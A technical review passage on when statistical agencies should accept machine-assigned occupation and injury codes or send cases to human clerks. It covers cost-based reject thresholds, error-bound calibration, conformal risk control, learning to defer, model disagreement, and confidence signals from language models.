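A random held-back sample can correct both problems if the agency records who assigned each code. In the example with codes A and B, holding back 5% of the 1,000 cases would send 50 to clerks, who would give about 45 of them code A and five code B. The agency could leave the machine's codes out of the training data and count each held-back case 20 times, so that it also represents 19 similar cases that the machine coded. On average, this would preserve the correct split of 90% to 10%. But five examples of code B are few, and some years would have only one or two. An agency that wants its next model to learn rare codes would have to hold back a larger sample, and its clerks would spend more of their time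 on cases that the machine usually gets right.

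## Selective prediction: cost-based thresholds and error guarantees

Machine-learning research on selective prediction provides a rule that assigns a cost to each review, which neither the Census Bureau's 2012 method nor the Bureau of Labor Statistics' rule does. It also provides methods for choosing a threshold that will keep the error rate below a stated limit, with a stated degree of confidence.

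### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best trade-off between errors and "rejects", the cases a program declines to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the rule for rejecting cases follows from assigning a cost to each outcome and minimising the expected total cost.

Let *p* be the probability that the machine's answer is right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, and a review costs *R*. The machine's answer should therefore stand when

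**(1 − p) × E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R ÷ E**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. It is 0.90 if an error costs 10 times as much as a review, and 0.98 if it costs 50 times as much. A better model doesn't change the threshold, but more of its answers will score above it.

The rule works only if the probabilities are correct. If answers with a score of 0.90 are right only 80% of the time, the machine will keep cases that it should send to a reviewer. When the scores are wrong by different amounts for different codes, separate thresholds can do better than a single one, which supports the per-code cutoffs used in the 1990 census.

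Chow's rule also assumes that a review has a fixed cost, as if the reviewer always got the answer right or made mistakes equally often on every case. If a clerk has a probability *h* of miscoding the case, a review really costs *R* + *h* × *E*. It is worthwhile only when

**(1 − p − h) × E > R**

Sending a case to a clerk is worthwhile only if the clerk is sufficiently more accurate than the machine to cover the cost of the review. In the hypothetical cases below, a review costs 1 and an error costs 10.

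| Type of answer | Machine error | Clerk error | Cost of accepting | Cost of review if clerks were always right | Cost of review with clerks' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Unusual job title | 40% | 5% | 4.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two plausible codes | 20% | 15% | 2.0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Very vague | 60% | 55% | 6.0 | 1 | 6.5 |

Once clerks' errors are counted, only the unusual job titles are worth reviewing. If clerks were always right, every type except the clear answers would be. The model and the clerks both miscode most of the vague answers, so reviewing 100 of them would remove only five errors. For these answers, the agency would do better to use a "non-specified" code or ask the respondent for more detail.

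When reviews cost nothing, the formula reduces to the combined-accuracy rule from the injury survey, which assigns each case to the model or the human reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right.

The formula can also help decide whether to use the matching rule that caused many of the industry errors in the 1990 census program. Switching off the rule would have removed about 11 errors and added 39 reviews, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 3.5 reviews. Ignoring the clerks' errors in this calculation would have lowered the threshold to 2.4 reviews.

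Deciding what an error costs is hard because the cost depends on how people will use the codes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that meaningful costs are hard to state in many applications, such as deciding when a self-driving car should hand control to its driver. Their method instead lets the user set a maximum error rate.

### A threshold with an error limit

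Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm starts with a model that is already trained. The user chooses a target for accepted-case error, such as 4%, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take a calibration set, a random sample of cases with known correct labels that played no part in training the model.
2. Run the model on these cases and sort them by score.
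3. Place the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
5. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
6. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, until the range is used up. With 2,000 cases this takes 11 steps.

The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and its bound. The guarantee applies to that bound, so the user still has to check that the bound is below the target. As in the injury survey's procedure, the scores only have to rank the cases. A score that ranks them badly reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound.

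With *k* errors among *n* accepted cases, the bound is the value of *b* that solves

**Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0 to k**

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate were *b*, and δ is the acceptable risk.

Suppose there are 30 errors in 1,200 accepted cases, an observed error rate of 2.5%. The true rate could easily be higher. If it were 3%, we would expect 36 errors, but about 18% of samples would still contain 30 or fewer. Solving the equation with δ at 5% gives a bound of 3.4%. If the true rate were that high, only one sample in 20 would contain 30 or fewer errors.

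To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.5%, an agency could allow no more than 20 errors in the 1,200 cases, an observed rate of 1.7%. A larger sample reduces the margin between the observed rate and the upper bound. With 300 errors in 12,000 cases, the observed rate is again 2.5%, but the upper bound is 2.7%.

These figures apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. A search tests several thresholds, as in the Census Bureau's 1990 procedure, and each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of search steps. With 11 steps, each bound has about a 0.45% chance of failing instead of 5%, and the bound on the error rate for 30 errors in 1,200 cases rises to 3.9%.

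Even this correction may be too small. The proof treats the threshold at each step as fixed, but the errors found at one step determine the next threshold. Depending on the labels, the search could have reached any of the 2,000 scores in the list.

Recent papers are stricter. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, uses the same binomial bound but fixes all the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, and corrects for every one. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) does the same when auditing how well software protects private data. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) allows every score in the calibration set as a threshold and divides δ by the number of cases.

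| Thresholds corrected for | Upper bound for 30 errors in 1,200 accepted cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 11 | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 4.9% |

An agency can avoid most of the penalty by listing a few thresholds before it sees the results. It can then pick whichever works best, and the bound still holds.

### The original image tests

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm, with δ set to 0.1%, on neural networks that classified photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten categories), CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories). The score was the network's highest predicted probability for any category. These networks are now long out of date.

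| Test | Target error | Coverage | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, right category among the top five | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

Another score, based on how much the network's answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, did about as well as the simpler score on the CIFAR images. On ImageNet it did much worse, with an error rate above 20% at 60% coverage, compared with 10% for the simpler score.

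The error on new images was below the target in every test, but the published bounds seem too low. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network accepted 78.22% of about 5,000 calibration images and misclassified 0.79% of those, or about 31 of 3,911. The published bound is 0.99%, but the paper's own formula gives about 1.3% for a single threshold and 1.5% with the correction for 13 steps. For the 2% target on ImageNet, which the abstract highlights, the formula gives about 2.3%. The calibration data therefore do not support the claim of 99.9% confidence.

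*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, where a wrong match could mislead a chemist.

### Limiting errors in the whole file

Statistical agencies usually care about errors in the whole finished file, not just in the accepted cases. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) set a threshold to limit these errors. They have experts label a random sample of cases from the file. For each possible threshold, they use the sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of all cases that would be left with machine errors. They then choose the threshold that lets the machine label the most cases while keeping this bound within the target error rate, and experts label the rest.

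This method needs no correction for trying many thresholds. As the model codes more cases, the number of errors it leaves in the file never falls. The method can therefore choose a threshold whose true error exceeds the target only if the bound is too low at the first point where that happens. Because this depends on a single bound, the chance of it is no more than the stated risk.

Another advantage of sampling from the file itself is that the guarantee covers that file and does not rely on old data resembling new data. A census office could draw the sample after the forms came in, but a monthly survey would need a new sample every month.

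The method's main weakness for occupation coding is that it treats the experts' labels as correct. In the earlier example of total error, it would count only the machine's 24 errors and give an error rate of 2.4%, when the true rate was 7.2%.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker promise that usually allows more coverage. To limit machine errors as a share of all cases, the rule is to use the lowest threshold at which

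**(errors among accepted calibration cases + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ target**

The added 1 in the numerator accounts for the possibility that the machine gets the next case wrong. With 1,999 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the rule allows 39 errors. A binomial bound with 95% confidence would allow only 29.

The extra ten errors are possible because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that an agency might have drawn. The set it drew may lead to a threshold with more than 2% error, and the chance of this can be close to one half. In a test on images of bowel polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have been over the limit. A survey that recalibrates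 every month might accept this, because good and bad months would balance out, but a census office calibrates only once, so it has no later calibrations to offset a bad threshold.

The original method also requires an error measure that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. Accepted-case error can rise, as it did in the earlier list of ten job descriptions. When a measure doesn't meet this requirement, the method can miss its target by a wide margin.

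*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to error among accepted cases. It adds a safety margin, which must be larger the more the chosen threshold can change when one calibration case is left out.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images, a target of 90% accuracy and 100 repetitions. Average accuracy was just below 90% without a margin and just above it with a margin of 0.6 percentage points. A method guaranteed to meet the target with 90% probability was much more conservative, and its results varied more between repetitions. The margin is estimated from the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that the estimate is always large enough.

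Other recent work makes these methods more practical. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) presents one version that recalculates a threshold for every new case and another that sets it once, which would be easier to use in production. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the original conformal risk control method can leave part of the permitted error unused, and gives a way to use it.

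### What the guarantees depend on

Except for the guarantee from Candès and colleagues' method, these guarantees require new cases to come from the same population as the calibration cases. Suppose the answers accepted at a threshold have a 2.5% error rate in the calibration data, with an upper bound of 3.9%. If a new kind of case then makes up 10% of the accepted answers and the machine gets 30% of those wrong, the error rate rises to about 5.3%, while the calculated bound stays at 3.9%.

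The Census Bureau's move to continuing surveys and the arrival of COVID-19 cases in the injury survey both brought such changes, so an agency has to keep auditing accepted cases after it sets the threshold.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of the calibration labels. If an agency uses ordinary clerks' codes as labels, it gets a bound on how often the model disagrees with the clerks, which may differ from how often the model is wrong.

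A bound on the overall error rate does not usefully limit the error rate for a single code. If 40 of the 1,200 accepted cases are welders and the machine gets 12 of them wrong, its error rate for welders is 30%, although the overall rate can still be 2.5%.

Bounding the error rate separately for each code takes a lot of data. If the calibration set has 15 accepted cases for a code and no errors, the 95% upper bound on that code's error rate is still 18%. Getting the bound below 5% takes at least 59 cases without an error. To get it below 5% for all 570 of the American Community Survey's occupation codes at once, with 95% confidence overall, the Census Bureau would need 183 error-free cases for each code. That is more than 100,000 cases in total, compared with 1,000 in the injury survey's gold standard.

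### Unequal effects on groups

A stricter threshold can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups and even lower accuracy for some, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

Jones and colleagues studied five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have not yet been treated. They divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the misleading clue, and measured accuracy in each group as they raised the threshold.

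Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, a test of identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

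Raising the confidence threshold can reduce accuracy on the remaining answers, because it removes low-confidence answers that are right as well as ones that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 cases in a group right. If a higher threshold removes 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones, 15 right and 35 wrong remain, and accuracy drops from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetrical distributions of confidence, a higher threshold improves accuracy in a group if the model was right more than half the time to begin with, and otherwise reduces it.

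They also compared each model with an imaginary one that accepted as many right answers and as many wrong answers, but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. When training minimised the worst group's error instead of the average error, accuracy improved in every group as the threshold rose. However, this training requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to.

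These results cover only the accepted cases, and the accuracy gap between groups may be smaller once clerks have coded the rest. Suppose the machine accepts 30% of one group's cases with 75% accuracy and 60% of another's with 95% accuracy. If clerks code the remaining cases in both groups with 90% accuracy, overall accuracy is 85.5% for the first group and 93% for the second. The gap falls from 20 points among the accepted cases to 7.5 points overall. If clerks are also less accurate for the first group, the overall gap will be larger.

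Later work mostly supports the warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that sending uncertain cases to people affects some groups more than others, because models tend to be least certain about groups with few examples in the training data. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) compared methods on income data from the American Community Survey, and the best methods on five of six fairness measures did not defer any cases.

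Fairness can also be a reason to defer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a model cannot always meet certain standards of fairness if it has to decide every case. The paper objects to deferring cases only because confidence is low, since this falls heavily on small groups. Its own method uses evidence from a larger, related group to decide cases in a small one, and defers only when the data rule out every consistent answer. For rare occupations, this would resemble using evidence from a broader occupation group, which could hide the differences that a detailed code is meant to record.

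### Learning where people make mistakes

If clerks were equally accurate on every case, their errors would only lower the threshold. With an error cost of 10, a review cost of 1 and a clerk error rate of 12%, the threshold would fall from 0.90 to 0.78. But clerks may find one case easy and another nearly impossible when the machine has given both the same score, and a single threshold on that score cannot separate them.

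*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a method called learning to defer, which trains a model on people's decisions as well as the correct answers. The training loss counts the model's error on cases it keeps and the person's error on cases it defers, plus an optional fixed penalty for each deferral. The model can therefore learn to keep a case it is likely to get wrong if people are even more likely to get it wrong.

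Madras and colleagues tested this on criminal records and health insurance data, using a second program to simulate the human decision-maker. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of the simulated decision-maker's decisions about younger defendants or male patients to make it unreliable for those groups. The model learned to defer fewer of those cases and more of the others. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated decision-maker alone.

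The tests favoured deferral because the simulated person had information that the model lacked. In the criminal data, where the task was to predict reoffending, the simulated person knew whether the defendant had later committed a violent offence, which revealed the correct answer for those who had. Clerks sometimes have extra information too, but it rarely settles the answer in this way.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, simplified the training by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, the model minimises

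**loss = −log P(correct answer) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × log P(defer)**

The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. The second rewards deferral only on cases that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a model that minimises this loss perfectly will defer exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. This is the rule from the start of the section when reviews are free, and they show that a review cost can be added.

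They tested the method on photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 online workers, using one worker's label, drawn at random, as the reviewer's answer. Reviewers working alone were right 95.22% of the time. The comparison method trained one model to classify the images and another to predict the reviewer's accuracy, then used either the classifier's answer or the reviewer's, whichever seemed more likely to be right.

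| Method | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% |
| Learning to defer, trained in two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Comparing two confidence estimates | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

Learning to defer was the most accurate method. For every 1,000 images, it made 12 fewer errors than the comparison method but sent about 278 more images to people, or about 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. The comparison method is the better of the two unless avoiding an error is worth more than 23 reviews. The experiment did not include a review cost, and a version of learning to defer that did might have outperformed both.

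A system that combines a classifier with a human reviewer can also treat groups less equally than either does alone. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the review of tweets for offensive language and measured how much more often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate for both groups, and 44.9 points when the comparison method combined the two. Perhaps the classifier decided the tweets it was confidently wrong about instead of passing them to the reviewer, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

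### When reviewers have limited time

A clerk can code only so many cases a day, so an agency may be unable to review every case that is worth the cost of review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fixed penalty for each deferred case in the training loss. Raising this penalty reduces the number of deferred cases, so an agency can raise it until its clerks can review all the cases that are still deferred.

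The limit on reviews makes it more important to choose the right cases. Suppose clerks have time for only 100 reviews, and there are 100 very vague answers and 100 unusual job titles, with the error rates in the first table. If clerks reviewed the cases with the lowest scores, they would review all the vague answers and remove five errors. Reviewing the unusual job titles instead would remove 35.

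Some methods also choose among reviewers. *PLACO* (2026) estimates which people would label a case correctly, given the machine's answer, and looks for a group whose combined judgement is worth its cost. An agency could use the same idea to send some cases straight to an expert instead of paying a clerk to review them first. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that controls how work is divided and can learn from cases that only some reviewers have labelled.

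To use any of these methods, an agency needs cases with both a clerk's code and a reliable correct code. The injury survey's gold standard has both, but its 1,000 cases are too few to show which of the hundreds of occupations clerks tend to get wrong. A model could probably learn broader patterns from them, such as whether clerks do better on short answers or misspelled ones. The agency would have to update those estimates as the mix of cases sent to clerks changed.

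## Injury narratives and language models: using disagreement as the signal

A simpler method than learning to defer is to run two models on every case and send the cases on which they disagree to a human reviewer. Researchers at Purdue University and the insurer Liberty Mutual tested this on descriptions of workplace injuries. Others have since applied the idea to language models, which often give an answer without a usable probability.

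Coding every injury report by hand is hard because there are so many. Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues studied automatic coding for a Canadian hospital programme that has collected more than 4 million records since 1990 (*Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, 2025).

### Two models that use the same words differently

In *A combined Fuzzy and Naïve Bayesian strategy*, Marucci-Wellman, Lehto and Corns started with more than 17,000 compensation claims from 2002 to 2004. Two experienced coders gave each claim's description one of about 40 two-digit event codes, such as "struck by" or "overexertion". The team dropped the cases on which the coders disagreed, then used 11,000 of the remaining 14,000 to build two models and the other 3,000 to test them.

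Both models rely on how often each word appeared with each code in the training cases. The first, naive Bayes, combines the evidence from every word in the description:

**score = P(code) × [P(word 1 | code) ÷ P(word 1)] × [P(word 2 | code) ÷ P(word 2)] × …**

The second, which the team called fuzzy Bayes, uses only the strongest clue:

**score = the largest value of P(word | code) × P(code) ÷ P(word)**

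By Bayes' rule, the fuzzy score is the share of training cases containing a certain word, or sequence of words, that had the code.

In one description, a nail from a nail gun hit a worker in the eye, and both models chose "struck by". The fuzzy model gave it a score of 0.79 based on the words "in eye" alone, and the naive model gave it 0.99 based on all the words. In another case, the models disagreed. The fuzzy model chose overexertion, with a score of 0.75, based on the words "lifting piece". The naive model also took account of words about slipping on ice and twisting the back, and chose "bodily reaction" with a score of 0.69. Disagreement therefore tends to pick out descriptions in which the strongest clue conflicts with the rest.

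### How often both models were wrong

The models agreed on 1,928 of the 3,000 test cases, or 64%, and 85% of those codes were right. On the 1,072 cases where they disagreed, the naive model was right 40% of the time and the fuzzy model 29%, and neither was right in the remaining 31%.

These rates are enough to roughly reconstruct the results. The last column shows what would have happened if the models had kept their individual overall accuracies but made unrelated errors.

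| Result | Cases | Cases if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,639 | 1,344 |
| Only naive Bayes right | 429 | 724 |
| Only fuzzy Bayes right | 311 | 606 |
| Both wrong | 621 | 326 |

Marucci-Wellman and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a match between two independent predictions should increase confidence in both. But their models were far from independent, because they had learned from the same cases and used the same words. Both models were wrong on the same case 621 times, almost twice as often as if their errors had been unrelated. In 289 of those cases they chose the same wrong code, so the agreement rule accepted it.

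Agreement is informative only to the extent that models make different mistakes. Two copies of the same model always agree, so comparing them can't help find errors. But suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and each spreads its wrong answers evenly over ten codes. In 1,000 cases, both would be right in 640 and they would share a wrong code in only four. If codes were accepted whenever the models agreed, more than 99% of the accepted codes would be correct, and people would review the other 356 cases.

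Real models rarely come close to this, since a misleading description tends to cause errors in both. An agency choosing a second model should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is slightly less accurate than the alternatives.

### Reviewing more cases

Marucci-Wellman and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which accepted a code only if the models agreed and the naive score was at least 0.89. This sent another 428 cases to people. About a third of the machine's codes for those cases were wrong, compared with about one in ten of the 1,500 it still accepted. A low score can therefore help identify errors in cases where the models agree.

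Two later studies used similar rules. *A practical tool for public health surveillance* (2015) describes a test on 15,000 claims, in which a case went to a person if two naive Bayes models disagreed or made a weak prediction. Marucci-Wellman, Corns and Lehto (2017), in *Classifying injury narratives of large administrative databases for surveillance*, compared a score threshold with agreement among several models.

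| Test | Cases sent to a person | Share reviewed | Final accuracy | Implied error among accepted codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Two models disagree | 36% | 90% | 15% |
| 2011 | Two models disagree, or the score is below 0.89 | 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 2015 | Two models disagree, or the prediction is weak | 32% | 87% | 19% |
| 2017 | Lowest 30% of logistic regression scores | 30% | 89% | 16% |
| 2017 | Three models do not all agree | 41% | 93% | 12% |

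The last column, like the 2011 accuracy figures, assumes that reviewers are always right. That is generous, especially since the 2011 test left out the descriptions on which two experienced coders had disagreed. If reviewers had miscoded 20% of the 1,072 disputed cases, the first rule's final accuracy would have been about 83% instead of 90%.

Final accuracy mostly rises with the share of cases reviewed, whichever rule selects them. In the 2017 study, requiring three models to agree sent 110 more cases per 1,000 to review than the score threshold did, and left 40 fewer errors. A stricter score threshold with the same number of reviews would have removed as many errors if 40 of the 110 additional codes (36%) were wrong. That is plausible, because codes near a threshold are wrong much more often than the average accepted code. The results therefore don't show that agreement works better than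 a score for the same number of reviews.

The 2017 paper recommends using the logistic regression score alone if few people are available to review cases. A team can also set a score threshold to produce any number of reviews, while the number of disagreements depends on the models. Marucci-Wellman and colleagues say that agreement gives more confidence if the models work in fundamentally different ways. Their best combination had two naive Bayes models, one using single words and the other pairs of words, and a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between categories instead of multiplying word probabilities.

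Other injury studies support using both model disagreement and low scores as signals for human review. *Computerized coding of injury narrative data from the National Health Interview Survey* describes a fuzzy Bayes model that coded 82.7% of 5,677 descriptions correctly. A score threshold of 0.9 would have sent about 33% of the descriptions to human reviewers. In *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data*, accuracy was higher when two models agreed and when the score was higher.

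### Rare kinds of injury

Among the codes accepted by agreement in 2011, recall was 99% for overexertion but only 42% for "struck against", which covers workers who bump into something. Precision was 83% for overexertion and 88% for "struck against". The models were usually right when they assigned "struck against", but they gave most injuries in that category another code.

Review helped these categories most, because the models disagreed more often about them. In several categories with low recall, more than half of the cases went to human reviewers, and recall in the finished file rose to at least 79%. With agreement alone, precision was above 90% for 11 of 18 categories, and adding the score threshold raised that number to 17.

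The 2015 study found consistently high precision even for very small categories, such as needle sticks and exposure to noise. But the system could still have missed many needle sticks, because nobody would have reviewed a case if both models gave it the same more common code. The 2017 paper concludes that coding rarer events accurately requires more sophisticated filtering or methods designed for them.

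### Getting a score from a language model

A general-purpose language model can code a description without training on thousands of coded cases, but it normally returns text without a confidence score. The Census Bureau's 2025 autocoder avoids this problem because its added output layers score every official code. With an ordinary chat model, an agency has to get a confidence signal another way.

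One option is to use token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each. If it writes a four-digit code as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole code is 0.72. But companies that sell access to a model may not provide these probabilities, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out. The probabilities can also be misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has settled on a code in its reasoning, that code's probability may be close to 1, even if another attempt would have produced a different code.

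Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that internal activity just after an answer accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what six measures based on token probabilities explained. Stated confidence therefore carries some information that token probabilities lack, but that information may not indicate whether the answer is right.

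An agency can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the score, or compare answers from different models. In tests of open-weight models, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement across repeated answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating answers by how likely they were to be right, but cost about ten times as much. Stated confidence changed with the format of the question, and the paper advises against using it alone to decide which cases to send to human reviewers.

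*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that reached conflicting conclusions: one favoured stated confidence, another favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third favoured repeated answers. It shows that which of token probabilities and stated confidence ranks higher can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same, so an agency would have to compare the signals on its own cases.

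### When a model repeats its mistakes

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from two models trained on the same data. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, if a system accepted the majority answer whenever at least 80% of the answers matched.

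| Model | Error on all questions | Coverage | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model repeated its answers most consistently but was no more accurate than the mini version. Its answers varied on 23% of questions. If those had gone to reviewers, the error rate on the remaining questions would have been only four percentage points lower than on the full set. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt, the two models were equally accurate and the larger one was again more consistent.

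Agreement was a better guide on AIME, a mathematics contest. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers seldom match by chance. Occupation coding also has hundreds of possible answers, but usually only a few are plausible for any description, so its results may fall between the two.

In a smaller test with 50 science questions, Ding compared three signals, which were agreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true. None was clearly best. Averaging the rankings from all three gave scores that differed from the true accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points, instead of 30 or more.

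Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes either. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But a more accurate model can still repeat its remaining mistakes.

### A model judge that passes cases on

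In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) studied language models that judge which of two texts is better, and counted a judgment as correct if it matched the choice of most human annotators. When a model's confidence was too low, the system passed the case to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence was also too low, the system gave no answer.

Token probabilities and stated confidence were both much too high, so the team tried a method called simulated annotators. They prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of one person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo on a set of chatbot answers. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

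| Signal | Accuracy | Average gap between score and accuracy | Ranking of right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 72.4% | 21.7 points | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 72.4% | 21.5 points | 0.550 |
| Five prompts with random preferences | 72.0% | 11.3 points | 0.705 |
| Five prompts with real people's preferences | 73.4% | 9.5 points | 0.723 |

Examples with random preferences did almost as well as examples with real ones, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompts. An agency could use this in occupation coding by varying the coded examples in each prompt, without knowing which clerk had coded them.

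The team then set a threshold for each model with a statistical guarantee like those in the previous section. For summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement with people, tested on 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's answers at a score of 0.90 or more gave 89.6% coverage but met the target in only 42% of the splits. The full system met the target in 90.8% of the splits with 55.7% coverage, and more than half of its answers came from the two cheaper models.

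The cases the system left undecided tended to be ones that people also found subjective. An agency using this design would send its clerks many cases on which they disagree with one another, so one clerk's decision would not be a reliable correction.

### Language models as occupation coders

In *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on 1,000 survey responses. For each response, a search program found the 20 most similar entries in the official codebook and added a catch-all code if those entries didn't include one. The model then chose a code, using 11 worked examples as a guide.

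The models chose the correct four-digit occupation code in 60% to 63% of cases, compared with about 51% for the interviewers who had coded the answers in the field. For industry, the models were right in 57% to 66% of cases, compared with about 48% for the interviewers. The cheapest model, GPT-5 Nano, cost $1.07 per 1,000 responses.

These interviewers, who were not specialist clerks, had to code during interviews with a 433-page codebook for occupations alone. The comparison may also be unfair to them. They heard the full answers but often wrote down only a few words. If the experts who supplied the correct codes relied on those notes, they may have marked some of the interviewers' well-informed codes as wrong. Rossow and colleagues attribute most of the models' remaining errors to incomplete descriptions and mistakes in the experts' codes.

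Some of the models' errors came from assumptions that fit richer countries better than Zambia. Models from different companies could easily share such assumptions, in which case comparing their answers would not reveal the errors.

Langezaal and colleagues built a system called OPERAG for health studies that have no coded cases to train on. A search program picks 30 entries from the official index, and a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer narrows them to five and then chooses one. The system repeats the last two steps five times and takes the most common answer.

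OPERAG gave the correct four-digit code for 42.6% of the 36,062 AsiaLymph job descriptions, below the human coders' agreement rate of 51% to 56%. The correct code was among the first 30 entries in 87.8% of cases and among the final five in 69.4%. OPERAG therefore lost the correct code most often in the final choice between similar occupations.

The five answers could also serve as a confidence score, with clerks reviewing every case in which the answers differ. But this check would probably miss some errors. Even after a majority vote, OPERAG coded only 2.3% of bookkeepers correctly and put 55.5% of them under accounting and bookkeeping clerks, a similar job at a different skill level.

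Many wrong codes did little harm to the system's main purpose, estimating exposure to hazards at work. Its codes correctly showed whether a person was exposed in 89.9% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the hazard. Among people who were actually exposed to aromatic solvents, however, the figure was only 72.7%.

### Old scores on unfamiliar data

Earlier coding tools were right in 46% to 79% of cases when their developers tested them on data similar to the data used to build them. On the AsiaLymph descriptions, three of these tools were right in only about 17% to 26% of cases.

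Langezaal and colleagues suggest several reasons for the fall. Two of the tools were trained on data with different wording and a different list of occupations. The third, CASCOT, matches text against an index and does not learn from coded cases, and it did best of the three. All three used only job titles, while OPERAG also used the tasks, the employer and its products. Training data therefore cannot fully explain the fall.

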